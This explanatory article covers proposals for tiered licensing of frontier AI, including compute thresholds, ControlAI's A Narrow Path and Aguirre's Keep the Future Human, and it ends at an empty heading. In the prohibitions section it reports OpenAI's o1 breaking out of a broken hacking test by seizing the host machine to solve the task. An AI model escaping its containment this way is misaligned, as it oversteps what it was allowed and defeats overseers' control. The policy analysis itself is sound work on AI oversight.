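# Tiered international licensing of frontier AI development

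## What a tiered licence is and what it could cover

Tiered licensing of frontier AI is a proposed form of regulation in which a company would need a licence before building or releasing the most capable AI systems. An authority could refuse, limit or withdraw the licence. Each tier would have its own permitted activities, duties and oversight, with stricter conditions for larger or more capable systems. In an international version, countries would all apply the same tiers, through a shared body or through national regulators that an outside body certifies.

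### Frontier models and training compute

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines the term in a way closer to what a regulator needs: highly capable general-purpose models that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Its examples of such capabilities include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control. The definition says "could" because many of the precautions the paper proposes apply before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous.

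Toner and Fist, two policy researchers who ran workshops on the subject in Washington, point out that "frontier" can mean either the leading edge of the field or everything above a set level of risk. The leading edge moves as the field advances, while a set level of risk eventually takes in models far behind the leaders. A licensing scheme needs one definition, and the choice largely determines whether it covers a handful of models or hundreds.

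Most schemes measure size by the computation that goes into training. A model consists largely of parameters, numbers that start out random. During a training run, computers pass text through the model in small pieces, or tokens (a token is a word or part of one), measure how badly the model predicted the next piece, and adjust the parameters to do better. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run, counted in FLOP. For the common type of language model, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this approximation:

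training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The online guide *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* explains the six. Each token costs about two operations per parameter on the way forward through the model, when it makes its prediction, and four more on the way back, when the computer works out how to change the parameters. A model with a trillion parameters (10¹²) and 20 trillion training tokens (2 × 10¹³) therefore needs

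6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

A regulator can check such a figure against the hardware used. The European Commission's second method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that peak they achieved. By its figures for Nvidia's H100 chip (a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, with half of that achieved), 50,000 chips would finish this run in about 56 days.

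The Commission accepts an error of up to 30% in the estimate, so a developer that declares 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP may have used anything from 0.84 to 1.56 × 10²⁶, which could be above or below a threshold of 10²⁶. The total also depends on what developers must count. If a developer generates 100 samples of private artificial data and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation used to generate all 100. It does not count testing or failed experiments. The total for a smaller model that learns from a large "parent" model also excludes the computation that trained the parent, so a capable small model can have a low total.

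A licence threshold fixed at 10²⁶ FLOP could go from covering one model to covering about 30 within two years. In the data behind *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, the first model above that threshold was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI projected around 30 notable models above it by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of about 10 and 80.

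### Permission, as opposed to notice

A developer that needs a licence cannot lawfully begin the activity until an authority approves it. Registration only requires the developer to tell the authority about the activity, and reporting requires it to keep supplying information. Certification is an assessor's finding that a firm or product meets a standard; if the scheme is voluntary, a firm can operate without the certificate. Under a prohibition, nobody can apply for permission, and in a licensing scheme this takes the form of a ceiling above which nobody can get a licence. Anderljung and colleagues also distinguish licensing from ordinary enforcement, in which a supervisor fines or publicly names a firm after it has broken a rule.

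In practice, registration and licensing can be hard to tell apart. Toner and Fist discuss a registry in which nobody could legally use, buy or sell a large model until its developer had registered it. The developer would only have to file the information, without needing an official's approval, though the legal restriction makes the scheme resemble a licence. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, combines the two ideas by describing licensing as a duty to register with a government body that then requires certain practices. The useful test is whether an official who objects to the filing can stop the training run.

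Regulation can be tiered without requiring licences. The EU's rules for general-purpose models use two compute thresholds. Under the European Commission's guidelines, training compute above about 10²³ FLOP is a sign that a model is general-purpose. The AI Act itself sets only the higher threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, above which a model is legally presumed to pose "systemic risk" and its developer has heavier duties. A developer that crosses this threshold must notify the Commission but does not need permission to train.

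### What a licence could attach to

An authority could license the developer, the training run, the data centre, or the release of the finished model.

A developer's licence works somewhat like a bank's. The authority examines the firm's security, management and record, then grants a licence that covers many models. This saves paperwork, but a well-run firm can still train a model with abilities that nobody expected. A licence for a single training run is more specific, but the authority has to decide before there is a model to test, based on the planned compute, the security arrangements and the developer's own risk assessment. A data-centre licence goes to whoever operates the chips, often a cloud company that rents them to AI developers. Toner and Fist warn that if the rules for large clusters of advanced chips become onerous, developers may learn to train on scattered or older chips,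 which are much harder to oversee.

A release licence resembles the approval of a new drug, in that outsiders can test a finished product. Release is the easiest stage to judge, but a licence there may come too late. Anderljung and colleagues give two main reasons. Thieves or insiders can take a model before its release, and a company may use a model internally, or test it on a small scale, long before offering it to the public. They cite LLaMA, a model Meta announced in February 2023. Meta gave the trained parameters only to researchers who applied, but within a week users had posted them on several websites. Withdrawing a licence would not have recovered the parameters, and the same is true of any open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Anderljung and colleagues point to experimental aircraft as a precedent for licensing at the development stage, since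 these need a special certificate in the United States before a test flight.

A licensing system can combine these options. Smith imagines Microsoft holding a licence for the data centres where OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, trains its models. OpenAI would apply for a second licence to train a model there and a third to offer it to customers. Smith also describes a simpler version with a single licence at release, which the authority grants only if the developer can show that it trained the model safely and securely.

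People sometimes use "tiered" to describe arrangements like this, where different activities need different kinds of licence. In the example, Microsoft's and OpenAI's licences cover different activities, and neither ranks above the other. A small developer would need the same set of licences as a large one. In the stricter sense, tiers are rising levels of risk, and the same activity carries heavier duties as the model grows. A scheme can be tiered in either sense or both. If it is both, a developer has to know which licences it needs and at what level.

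### A simple three-level scheme

The table sets out an invented scheme with rising levels. The thresholds are round numbers chosen for illustration.

| Level | Training compute | What the developer may do | What it must do | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP | Train and release after registering | Report compute, test results and security practices | Officials read the reports and can ask for records |
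| 2 | 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP | Train under licence in an approved data centre; release needs a second licence | Assess risks before the run, guard the model against theft, admit outside testers | Auditors visit before the run and check the computing logs afterwards |
| 3 | 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP | Train under licence for stated uses; no open-weight release | Submit a safety case and pause at agreed points for tests | Inspectors stay on site and can halt the run |
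| Ceiling | Above 10²⁸ FLOP | Nothing; no licence is available | | Officials look for unlicensed runs |

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Level 1 requires only registration. The trillion-parameter model in the example above falls in level 2. If its developer tripled both the parameters and the training data, the compute would rise ninefold, to 1.08 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the next run would need a level 3 licence.

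The three right-hand columns have to increase together. If a level 3 permission came with only level 1 inspection, the developer's word would be the main assurance about the most dangerous work. Resident inspectors at level 1 would cost a great deal and probably find little. The levels also depend on compute because the developer knows roughly how much it will use before it starts.

Once a model exists, regulators can base release rules on its assessed risk instead of its size, and Anderljung and colleagues outline four tiers of such rules. A model with no severe risk faces no extra restrictions. If testers find no severe risk but remain unsure, the developer monitors the model closely for a period, perhaps 12 months, and keeps its parameters from high-risk parties. A model with some severe risks and some safe uses is released with safeguards such as identity checks on customers. If nobody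 can confidently reduce a model's severe risks, the developer does not release it and should consider deleting it. A full scheme might well use compute to decide who may train a model and risk tiers like these to decide who may release one.

### Where the idea came from

The proposal reached a wide public on 16 May 2023, at a US Senate subcommittee hearing (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he would form an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away. Asked where to set the threshold, he said that compute would be the easiest measure but capability would be more accurate, and gave the example of a model that could help create new biological agents. He added that the scheme was meant for much more powerful systems than those that existed at the time.

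Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of the industry, favoured a process like the approval of medicines, in which outside scientists would review a safety case. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed with both and wanted existing agencies to enforce rules for particular uses of AI. When Senator Lindsey Graham pressed her on licences, she conceded only that some tools might "potentially" need one. Graham also raised China, and Altman answered that the controls would need to work globally, though not necessarily through a world organisation.

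Anderljung and colleagues turned the suggestion into a design later that year. Their main addition was to separate a licence to deploy a model from a licence to develop one, and they argued that licensing deployment alone might not be enough. They wrote that licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities and might be excessive for the models of 2023. They also warned that regulation can strengthen established firms. Several of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which would have been among the first applicants.

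Toner and Fist, whose workshops also drew on OpenAI and Microsoft staff as technical contributors, listed licences to train among the ideas that would be hard to implement at the time. They argued that risk management for frontier models had no mature best practices, agencies lacked expertise, and a heavy burden would encourage evasion. They preferred to start with a registry, which could build the expertise a stricter regime would need. These objections are more about readiness than principle, and they weaken if regulators gain that expertise.

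The industry's enthusiasm did not last. By May 2025, Altman was asking the Senate for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025).

No international licence for AI development existed in December 2026, and no developer needed an international body's permission to start a training run. Officials in the United States had approved model releases that year without a licensing law, and 21 countries had called for oversight. Most existing arrangements between countries were less binding than a licence. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) list earlier principles, codes of conduct and summits, and note that many rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles.

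Stricter agreements have been proposed, and Scholefield and colleagues review a number of them. The usual case for going beyond national law is that the chip supply chain is global, that harm from AI crosses borders, and that competing governments may neglect safety. Most of these proposals set their thresholds in training compute, from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. The lowest threshold would cover even small models, such as the eight that the European Commission uses as worked examples, which have 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters and all exceed 10²¹ FLOP many times over. Some proposals add a second tier, in which only a joint international laboratory may build models, and a few add a third, in which nobody may. One draft treaty, by Tolga Bilge, sets the threshold for that ban at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Grok-3 had already exceeded four times that amount in February 2025, so a treaty on those terms would have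 to deal with existing models as well as planned ones.

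## A Narrow Path: separate licences for training, computing power and applications

In 2024 ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, published *A Narrow Path*, one of the more detailed licensing plans. Superintelligence here means AI that is smarter than humans across a general range of tasks. Andrea Miotti, the plan's lead author, says in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI* that he believes building such a system with present knowledge would kill everyone. The plan's first aim is therefore to stop anyone from building one for 20 years. Miotti calls this period a "forcing function" because it makes him and his co-authors ask whether each measure would hold for that long.

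The plan in *A Narrow Path* has three phases. Countries first pass national laws, including a licensing law, then build international institutions to keep those laws from collapsing under competition, and finally develop a science of intelligence good enough to build powerful AI safely. ControlAI later condensed the licensing part into a short brief for legislators, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, with separate British and American versions. Its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI*, sent to the White House in March 2025, has nearly the same text. In every version, the government institute that already tests AI models becomes a regulator with the power to license.

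### The three licences

A developer needs a training licence for any run above 10²⁵ FLOP. To apply, it must submit a detailed plan for reducing the risks, including procedures for shutting down a system that turns out to be unacceptably dangerous. In the general and British briefs, this plan must match the commitments made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. ControlAI's American brief does not mention Seoul in this requirement, and under it the developer must explain how it will manage the risks of the model's intended use. None of the versions specifies how good a plan has to be or how long the regulator may take to decide.

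Cloud companies and data centres need a compute licence if their hardware can run faster than 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. They must track their chips and check who their customers are, much as banks do. This should give the regulator a second source of information about large training runs. If a developer never applied for a training licence, the data centre's records could still show a customer using enough chips for long enough to need one.

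An application licence covers products built on a licensed model. In the American version, the company declares the product's purpose and the sector in which people will use it. Approval is automatic if the application adds no significant capability, though the company still needs any approval its sector requires. A tool that summarises contracts would presumably be approved automatically. If a security firm gave the same model further training in hacking, the regulator would want to review it. ControlAI argues that without the American design, a company might build a dangerous general-purpose model and seek approval for only one narrow use.

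Automatic approval would have to cover most licence requests, since many companies build on the same few models. It also depends on someone deciding whether an upgrade is significant, and the applicant will usually know the most about that.

Under the general brief, if a developer breaks one of the prohibitions described below, the regulator can revoke its licences, delete its AI systems and prosecute it. The full plan goes as far as dissolving a company and auctioning its assets. The briefs set no specific penalty for a data centre that neglects its customer checks, although losing its licence would presumably be a serious enough threat.

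The tiers in what ControlAI calls a "three-tiered licensing system" are kinds of licence, as in Smith's example of Microsoft and OpenAI. Developers planning runs of 2 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would apply for the same training licence, and the briefs set no heavier duties for the larger run. Only the full plan distinguishes rising levels of risk, with a second, higher set of compute limits.

### What the thresholds catch

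The peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip, 989 trillion FLOP per second, gives the size of the smallest data centre that would need a licence:

10¹⁷ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 101 chips.

About 40 chips would be enough if they were two and a half times as fast as the H100, roughly the speed of the next generation. The briefs also don't specify which kind of arithmetic counts. An H100 runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on the 16-bit numbers used for the figure above, so 50 H100s would cross the threshold if 8-bit speed counted.

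A site this small could hardly carry out a run that needs a training licence. If its chips achieve half their peak speed, reaching 10²⁵ FLOP takes

10²⁵ ÷ (0.5 × 10¹⁷) = 2 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 6.3 years.

Even at full speed it would take more than three years. A developer who wanted to finish in 90 days would need about 2,600 H100s.

The low threshold makes it harder to escape the rules by splitting a run between small sites. Seven sites just under 10¹⁷ FLOP/s could together reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a year if passing data between them took no time. In practice it is slow, and Miotti expects this to make such runs inefficient. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful decentralised training run has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model.

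The drawback is that the compute licence also covers sites far below the frontier. At the $40,000 that Astral Codex Ten gives as the price of an H100, the 100 chips needed to reach the threshold cost about $4 million, which a university or mid-sized company could afford. Inspectors would also have trouble finding sites whose owners did not apply. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. A 100-chip site uses around a hundredth of that power. Sales records help, but hundreds of thousands to millions of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips have no known owner.

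The training threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is the same as the EU's threshold for systemic risk. When ControlAI chose it, it was roughly the scale of OpenAI's GPT-4, which was released in March 2023 and, by outside estimates, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. By December 2026 the threshold almost certainly covered every leading model from the large American companies, along with many that were no longer near the frontier. Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP, so the number above 10²⁵ must be larger.

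Some capable models still fall below the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and a fixed threshold becomes a less reliable measure of capability as training methods improve. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the threshold, yet it performed about as well as the leading American models of mid-2024.

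Miotti accepts that compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, and proposes a second trigger. Governments would test AI systems on the same tasks as human remote workers, and a system that outperformed the workers would be treated as having crossed a compute threshold. The test would catch an unexpectedly capable small model, but only after its developer had lawfully trained it without a licence.

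### Prohibitions at every size, and the board

ControlAI would also ban four things outright, even for models too small to need a licence. One is superintelligence, which the briefs describe as AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks.

Another is any "unbounded" AI, meaning a system whose developer cannot make a safety case about its dangerous capabilities. Miotti compares this with bridge-building, where engineers work out the maximum load before anyone drives across. A program that only reads cancer scans is easy to bound in this way. For a general-purpose model, Miotti suggests that a developer might show that the training data contained no chemistry, so that the model could not help with chemical weapons. (The American brief gets this rule backwards through a stray "cannot", and the White House submission has the intended wording.)

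The ban on "environmental breakout" covers systems that escape the computers or networks meant to contain them. Miotti's example comes from OpenAI's 2024 tests of its o1 model. The testers gave o1 a hacking challenge that was accidentally broken, and the model gained control of the machine hosting the test, started a new copy of the challenge and solved that. The rule would also cover access to outside systems that the developer has authorised, if the regulator considers that access too extensive to be safe. AI agents are useful largely because they can work in other systems, so the rule's effect on them would depend heavily on the regulator's judgement.

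The last ban is on AIs improving other AIs. For developers below the licensing thresholds, all four bans would work like ordinary criminal law. These developers file nothing in advance, so the regulator would probably learn of a breach from an informant or an accident.

A board of experts would set the thresholds and decide which capabilities bring a model under the licensing rules. It could move the 10²⁵ threshold without new legislation and order the shutdown of a model or application. A separate scientific group would advise it. The American version puts a commission in charge of the regulator, with members nominated by the president, confirmed by the Senate and drawn about equally from the two parties. Fees from licensed companies could pay for the regulator, as drug companies' fees help fund the US Food and Drug Administration. ControlAI's British brief keeps the regulator under the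 science ministry. The briefs do not limit how far or how often the board may move a threshold. This lets the board respond quickly, but makes it hard for a company to know what rules will apply to a data centre that takes years to build.

### The dispute over AIs improving AIs

Miotti regards this ban as necessary for all the other rules to work. If AI systems can improve themselves or each other at machine speed, they can outgrow any limit on compute or capability before people notice.

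Soon after the plan came out, one reader objected that the ban addressed few dangers that the other rules did not already cover, and that it would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to do much. ControlAI replied that it had narrowed the ban with a new term, "found systems", meaning AI systems that a computer finds through mathematical optimisation rather than programs that people write line by line. The ban applies only when one found system improves another, which ControlAI said would leave most software unaffected. The counterargument was that ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI product of recent years are also found systems.

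The critics are right about the definition of "found systems". It separates modern AI from ordinary software, but not harmless uses of modern AI from dangerous ones, and almost every model in an AI laboratory is a found system. When the Future of Life Institute's interviewer asked about an OpenAI researcher who uses a language model to write code for OpenAI's own systems, Miotti relied instead on how much the AI helps. The plan was meant to stop GPT-4 from "considerably" helping to develop GPT-5, but not to stop a company from using AI to transcribe its meetings, and courts would settle the cases in between. The definition does not measure that help, and there is no agreed measure to use instead. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* started from the observation that people had not agreed which signs of self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring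 or a pause.

By 2026 what Miotti had wanted to prevent was normal practice. AI wrote most of the code at the leading laboratories and did a growing share of their research. In June the programmer Simon Willison republished on his weblog a complaint by the AI researcher Jeremy Howard that Anthropic, then the company with the top-ranked model, was using that model for its own frontier research (Willison 2026). In September Willison noted that spending on AI per researcher, apparently at OpenAI, had started rising much faster in late July, and guessed that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Under the 2024 wording, every leading laboratory would have had to change how it worked or stop. ControlAI might well accept that, since it wants to stop this kind of development. But its claim that the rule would affect only a small part of AI activity no longer holds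 for the companies the rule is mainly aimed at.

ControlAI's next proposal, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, is more precise. This draft law for the United Kingdom would ban work towards AI research that AI systems carry out "with material autonomy". A system has material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the research, and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. A researcher could apparently still design an experiment and have a model write the code. Having an agent run 50 experiments overnight, choosing each one based on the last, would probably be illegal unless a person had approved the choices beforehand. The definition leaves room for argument about what counts as a "stage", and a laboratory might try to cover a week of automated work with one approval.

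The bill is broader than the plan in another respect. Miotti said in 2024 that the rule did not cover the use of AI to design chips, but the bill's list of restricted research includes designing specialised AI hardware. Under the bill, individuals could face up to life imprisonment, and large companies could be fined up to 10% of worldwide turnover.

The bill has no counterpart to the training licence. It would make developing superintelligence a crime and have ministers prescribe precautions for other AI developers. Large providers of computing power would have to join a public register and keep records of their customers, but they would not need a licence. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill in September 2026 as a private member's bill, a type that rarely becomes law, as Out-Law News noted in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The government declined to support it but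 was exploring narrower measures, as Figueiredo reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). At an event in Parliament the day before, speakers had called for licences for advanced AI, according to Figueiredo's *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* (2026).

### The international phase

The plan's second stage adds two international bodies. An International AI Safety Commission, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would monitor the world's stock of computing power and check that each country had a licensing system and enforced the prohibitions. Countries could also monitor one another. Under the plan, national regulators should be independent of politics, which critics doubt would be possible in China. The other body, a shared laboratory called the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD), would do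 more advanced work than private companies would be allowed to do, under the kind of security governments use for military secrets.

Miotti had already set out the basic arrangement in an earlier paper, *Taking control* (2023). Most AI development would fall below a "danger threshold" and carry on as before. Above that, an internationally certified regulator would have to review each project. Above a higher "moratorium threshold", only a multinational consortium could work. *A Narrow Path* gives the consortium's role to GUARD, and Koopmanschap and Barten list its two sets of limits:

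| | Training run | Data centre | Data centre's size in H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing or monitoring above | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | about 100 |
| Prohibition above | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | about 10,000 |

Miotti explains the limit on data centres by analogy with "breakout time", the time a country would need to build a nuclear weapon after deciding to break its commitments. A data centre at the upper limit, running its chips at half their peak speed, would need 6.3 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. Getting there sooner would require bringing in more chips, which inspectors might notice. A site of this size would use around 10 megawatts, which is about the smallest that satellites can reliably detect. But the same site could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 23 days, so the regulator would need to follow its work closely to stop an unlicensed run of that smaller size.

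In 2024 Miotti called the data-centre limit "pretty high". The 50,000-chip cluster in the earlier example is about five times the limit and finishes its run in 56 days. A company with a licence could still do that run, but it would take about nine months on the largest permitted site. Operators of existing data centres above the limit would have to shut down part of their hardware, divide it between separate sites or hand it over to GUARD.

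GUARD would share its results with member countries after tests had shown the results to be safe, and countries that broke the rules would face sanctions. The interviewer doubted that a country such as Nigeria could count on the benefits, since knowledge that helps cure diseases can also help create them. Miotti agreed that the problem would remain and said that GUARD might release some results only to member governments. ControlAI described the deal differently to the White House in 2025, saying that Britain, France, China and others would accept American safety standards, impose equivalent rules on their own companies and pay a share of the cost.

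The plan also gives little detail on how new chips would come under control. Koopmanschap and Barten list on-site inspectors, a register of chip locations and remote shutdown of hardware among its measures, but not tracking chips from the factory or inspecting the factories. They consider tracking from the factory feasible because so few companies make advanced chips. Without it, the commission would depend much more on finding hidden data centres, which they expect to be the first part of enforcement to fail as the computing power needed for a dangerous model falls.

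## Keep the Future Human: tiers set by autonomy, generality and intelligence

ControlAI's briefs put the same duties on every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP, whatever the finished model can do. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposes sorting systems mainly by their abilities. He wants governments to "close the gates" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and above all to superintelligence. A large industry would still build what he calls Tool AI, systems that people can reliably control. The institute had already backed tiered licensing within the United States in *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, a joint letter with the youth group Encode Justice. *Keep the Future Human* gives Aguirre's own views, and its appendixes extend the tiers to other countries.

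### Three properties and their combination

Aguirre reads A-G-I as autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy is how far a system acts without human direction. Generality is the range of tasks it can do and how readily it learns new ones, and intelligence is its competence at those tasks. A self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, is extremely good at that task and useless at others. GPT-4 could attempt almost any task, but it usually performed below expert level and acted only when someone asked it to.

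*Keep the Future Human* argues, roughly, that people keep some means of control as long as a system lacks at least one of the three properties: autonomy, generality or intelligence. A narrow system stays within a field its designers chose, a passive one leaves the action to a person, and people can check and overrule a weak one. A system with all three could pursue a goal in almost any field at least as competently as the people trying to stop it. So far only humans combine the three, so such a system could replace workers outright, and could also do AI research and improve itself.

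Aguirre accepts that the other systems can also be dangerous. He compares an AI tool to a chainsaw and AGI to a pet tiger. Even a passive chatbot could help someone make a chemical weapon, and he wants strong restrictions on releasing powerful models that anyone can modify.

### The ladder of tiers

A system is strong in autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. It is strong in generality if it has a wide scope, succeeds at tasks it wasn't specifically trained for, and has a significant ability to learn more. It is strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best and, for a general model, across a broad range of tasks. The number of strong properties determines the system's risk tier (RT), except for the top tier.

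| Tier | What puts a system there | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; national authorities may require a safety case |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Register with the developer's national authority | Safety case showing that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level; independent audits; approval in every country where people can use the model |
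| RT-3 | Strong in all three | National authority approves a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing that limit on risk, and showing security, controllability, alignment with human values, resistance to misuse and an off switch nobody can remove |
| RT-4 | Over 10²⁷ FLOP in training or 10²⁰ FLOP/s in use | Barred until countries agree to raise the cap | Barred on the same terms |

Only RT-3 involves a licence to train. In RT-2 the developer registers the training run and needs permission only to release the model, but must get it from every country where people can use the model. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can block users in countries that have not approved it, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot, so on a literal reading a single country's refusal would stop the release. Aguirre does not exempt open-weight models, and says regulators should assume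 that users will remove any safeguard they can.

The word "guaranteeing" makes RT-3 much stricter than it first looks. Aguirre uses "guarantee" to mean a justified estimate of the probability of failure, like the failure rates engineers publish for machines. He argues that the behaviour of current general models is unpredictable even in principle, and he expects guarantees to come from quite different designs with mathematically proven properties. Until someone builds those, RT-3's licensing requirement would act as a ban. He seems to intend this, since he describes the whole package as a prohibition on full AGI.

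### The caps on training and speed

The caps apply to any system, so they would bar even a model that only predicted the weather if it exceeded them. The training cap, 10²⁷ FLOP, matches the upper limit in *A Narrow Path*. In March 2025 Aguirre wrote that no one had yet used that much compute, but Grok-3 had already passed 10²⁶ FLOP, so the largest training run was within a factor of ten of the cap. Developers would report the compute of every model above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and American regulators would register training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP even where the tier table lists no requirements.

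Aguirre counts compute more strictly than the European Commission does. His total includes every computation that could have affected a model's output, back to the last point where a person significantly changed the input. Suppose a developer spends 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP training a small model on text from a parent model trained with 9.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The Commission would leave out the parent's training. Aguirre would include it, bringing the total to at least 1.03 × 10²⁷ FLOP and making the small model illegal under his proposal.

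The speed cap limits how much computing one system may use each second while it runs. At the H100's peak speed, 10²⁰ FLOP/s is the output of about 101,000 chips. Aguirre estimates that a model needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to handle text as fast as a person, which would put the cap at 10,000 to 100,000 times human pace. His estimate is probably much too high. It rests on a figure of 560 trillion operations per token for GPT-4, and at two operations per parameter that implies a model with 280 trillion parameters. A model with a trillion parameters, producing seven tokens a second, needs only

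2 × 10¹² × 7 = 1.4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s,

and the cap is about seven million times that. Chips rarely reach their peak speed when generating text, which would narrow the gap.

The cap is far tighter for a model that reasons at length before answering. By Aguirre's figures, OpenAI's o3 used 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP on each puzzle in one abstract reasoning test, and people solve such puzzles in 10 to 100 seconds. Matching human speed would therefore take about 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which is the cap. Whether a deployment exceeds the cap also depends on what counts as one system. Presumably, the compute used by a thousand connected agents dividing a single project would be added together, but the compute used by a million customers' separate chats would not.

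Better algorithms would weaken both caps. Aguirre cites a finding that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, and accepts that a cap would not stay useful for long if general models improved as fast. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁷ FLOP in March 2025 would need about 2 × 10²⁶ by December 2026 and 10²⁵ by early 2030.

### Strict liability and the safe harbours

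The EU's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law, and Aguirre doubts there is time to wait for similar regulation. He would begin with liability, which a legislature can clarify without first writing detailed technical standards. Someone who sues a developer normally has to show that it was at fault. For systems strong in all three properties, liability would be strict, so the developer would pay for harm even if it had been careful, as companies that transport explosives do. Liability would also be joint and several, meaning that a victim could recover the whole sum from any responsible company, and the companies would then divide the cost among themselves. Executives and directors would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

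A safe harbour is an exemption that returns the developer to ordinary, fault-based liability. The developer can claim one by making a safety case that its system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable, and an agency or accredited auditor must approve that case. Small models have a separate exemption, with limits no more than a tenth of the caps, and the developer only has to supply credible compute figures to claim it.

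The small-model exemption could let an efficient model escape strict liability even if it were strong in all three properties and so belonged in RT-3. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, DeepSeek-V3 would have been exempt, since it used about a thirtieth of that amount. A legislature could set a lower limit but would have to keep lowering it.

Once licensing began, following the rules would become the safe harbour, and weak, narrow or passive systems would move into the lighter tiers. Aguirre thinks liability is the wrong long-term tool for preventing disasters, because lawsuits take years and fines may do little to deter very large companies.

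His institute, the Future of Life Institute, has since developed the liability idea separately in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill published in July. The bill would make frontier developers strictly liable when they cause catastrophic harm, for example if a model helps someone develop a biological weapon. A passive chatbot could do that, and its developer might have claimed a safe harbour under the 2025 essay's proposal.

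### From an American pause to an international agency

National authorities would issue the licences under Aguirre's plan, and the international agreement would mainly govern the caps. The United States would start by asking companies that operate there, or use chips made there, to stop any new training run above 10²⁷ FLOP. It would press other countries to do the same and could lift the pause if they refused. Within about a year it would set up the register of runs and require chip makers to build in controls. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would then negotiate a treaty and create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

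Members would impose the same hardware rules at home and restrict exports of advanced chips to countries outside the treaty. The agency and the members would agree on computing limits, which each country would then write into law. The agency could lower the limits to offset better algorithms, or raise them if developers could prove their systems safe. The plan makes both common standards for models below the cap and international review of safety cases optional. Two members could therefore put the same model in different tiers.

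Much of the enforcement would be built into the chips. A cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission from a remote "governor", by default the company that sold the chips. The governor could release computing time in small instalments, and the model would stop when they ran out. The governor could also limit which chips connect to each other and check where they are by timing a signed reply. A chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres, because no signal travels faster than light. Aguirre suggests that each permission could require signatures from several governors, which might reassure a country that feared a rival could switch off its data centres.

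Aguirre considers all this practical because one company makes the machines that etch advanced chips and another manufactures most of the chips. But he says the United States and China must each first decide, for their own reasons, not to build superintelligence. At the United Nations in September 2026, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Aguirre (2026) responded in *Statement* that every country should immediately require licences both before development and before release. He added that countries should halt work on recursive self-improvement and bar companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements from their markets. The statement mentions neither tiers nor caps, but it is only a few paragraphs long, so the omission may mean little.

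### Classifying three systems

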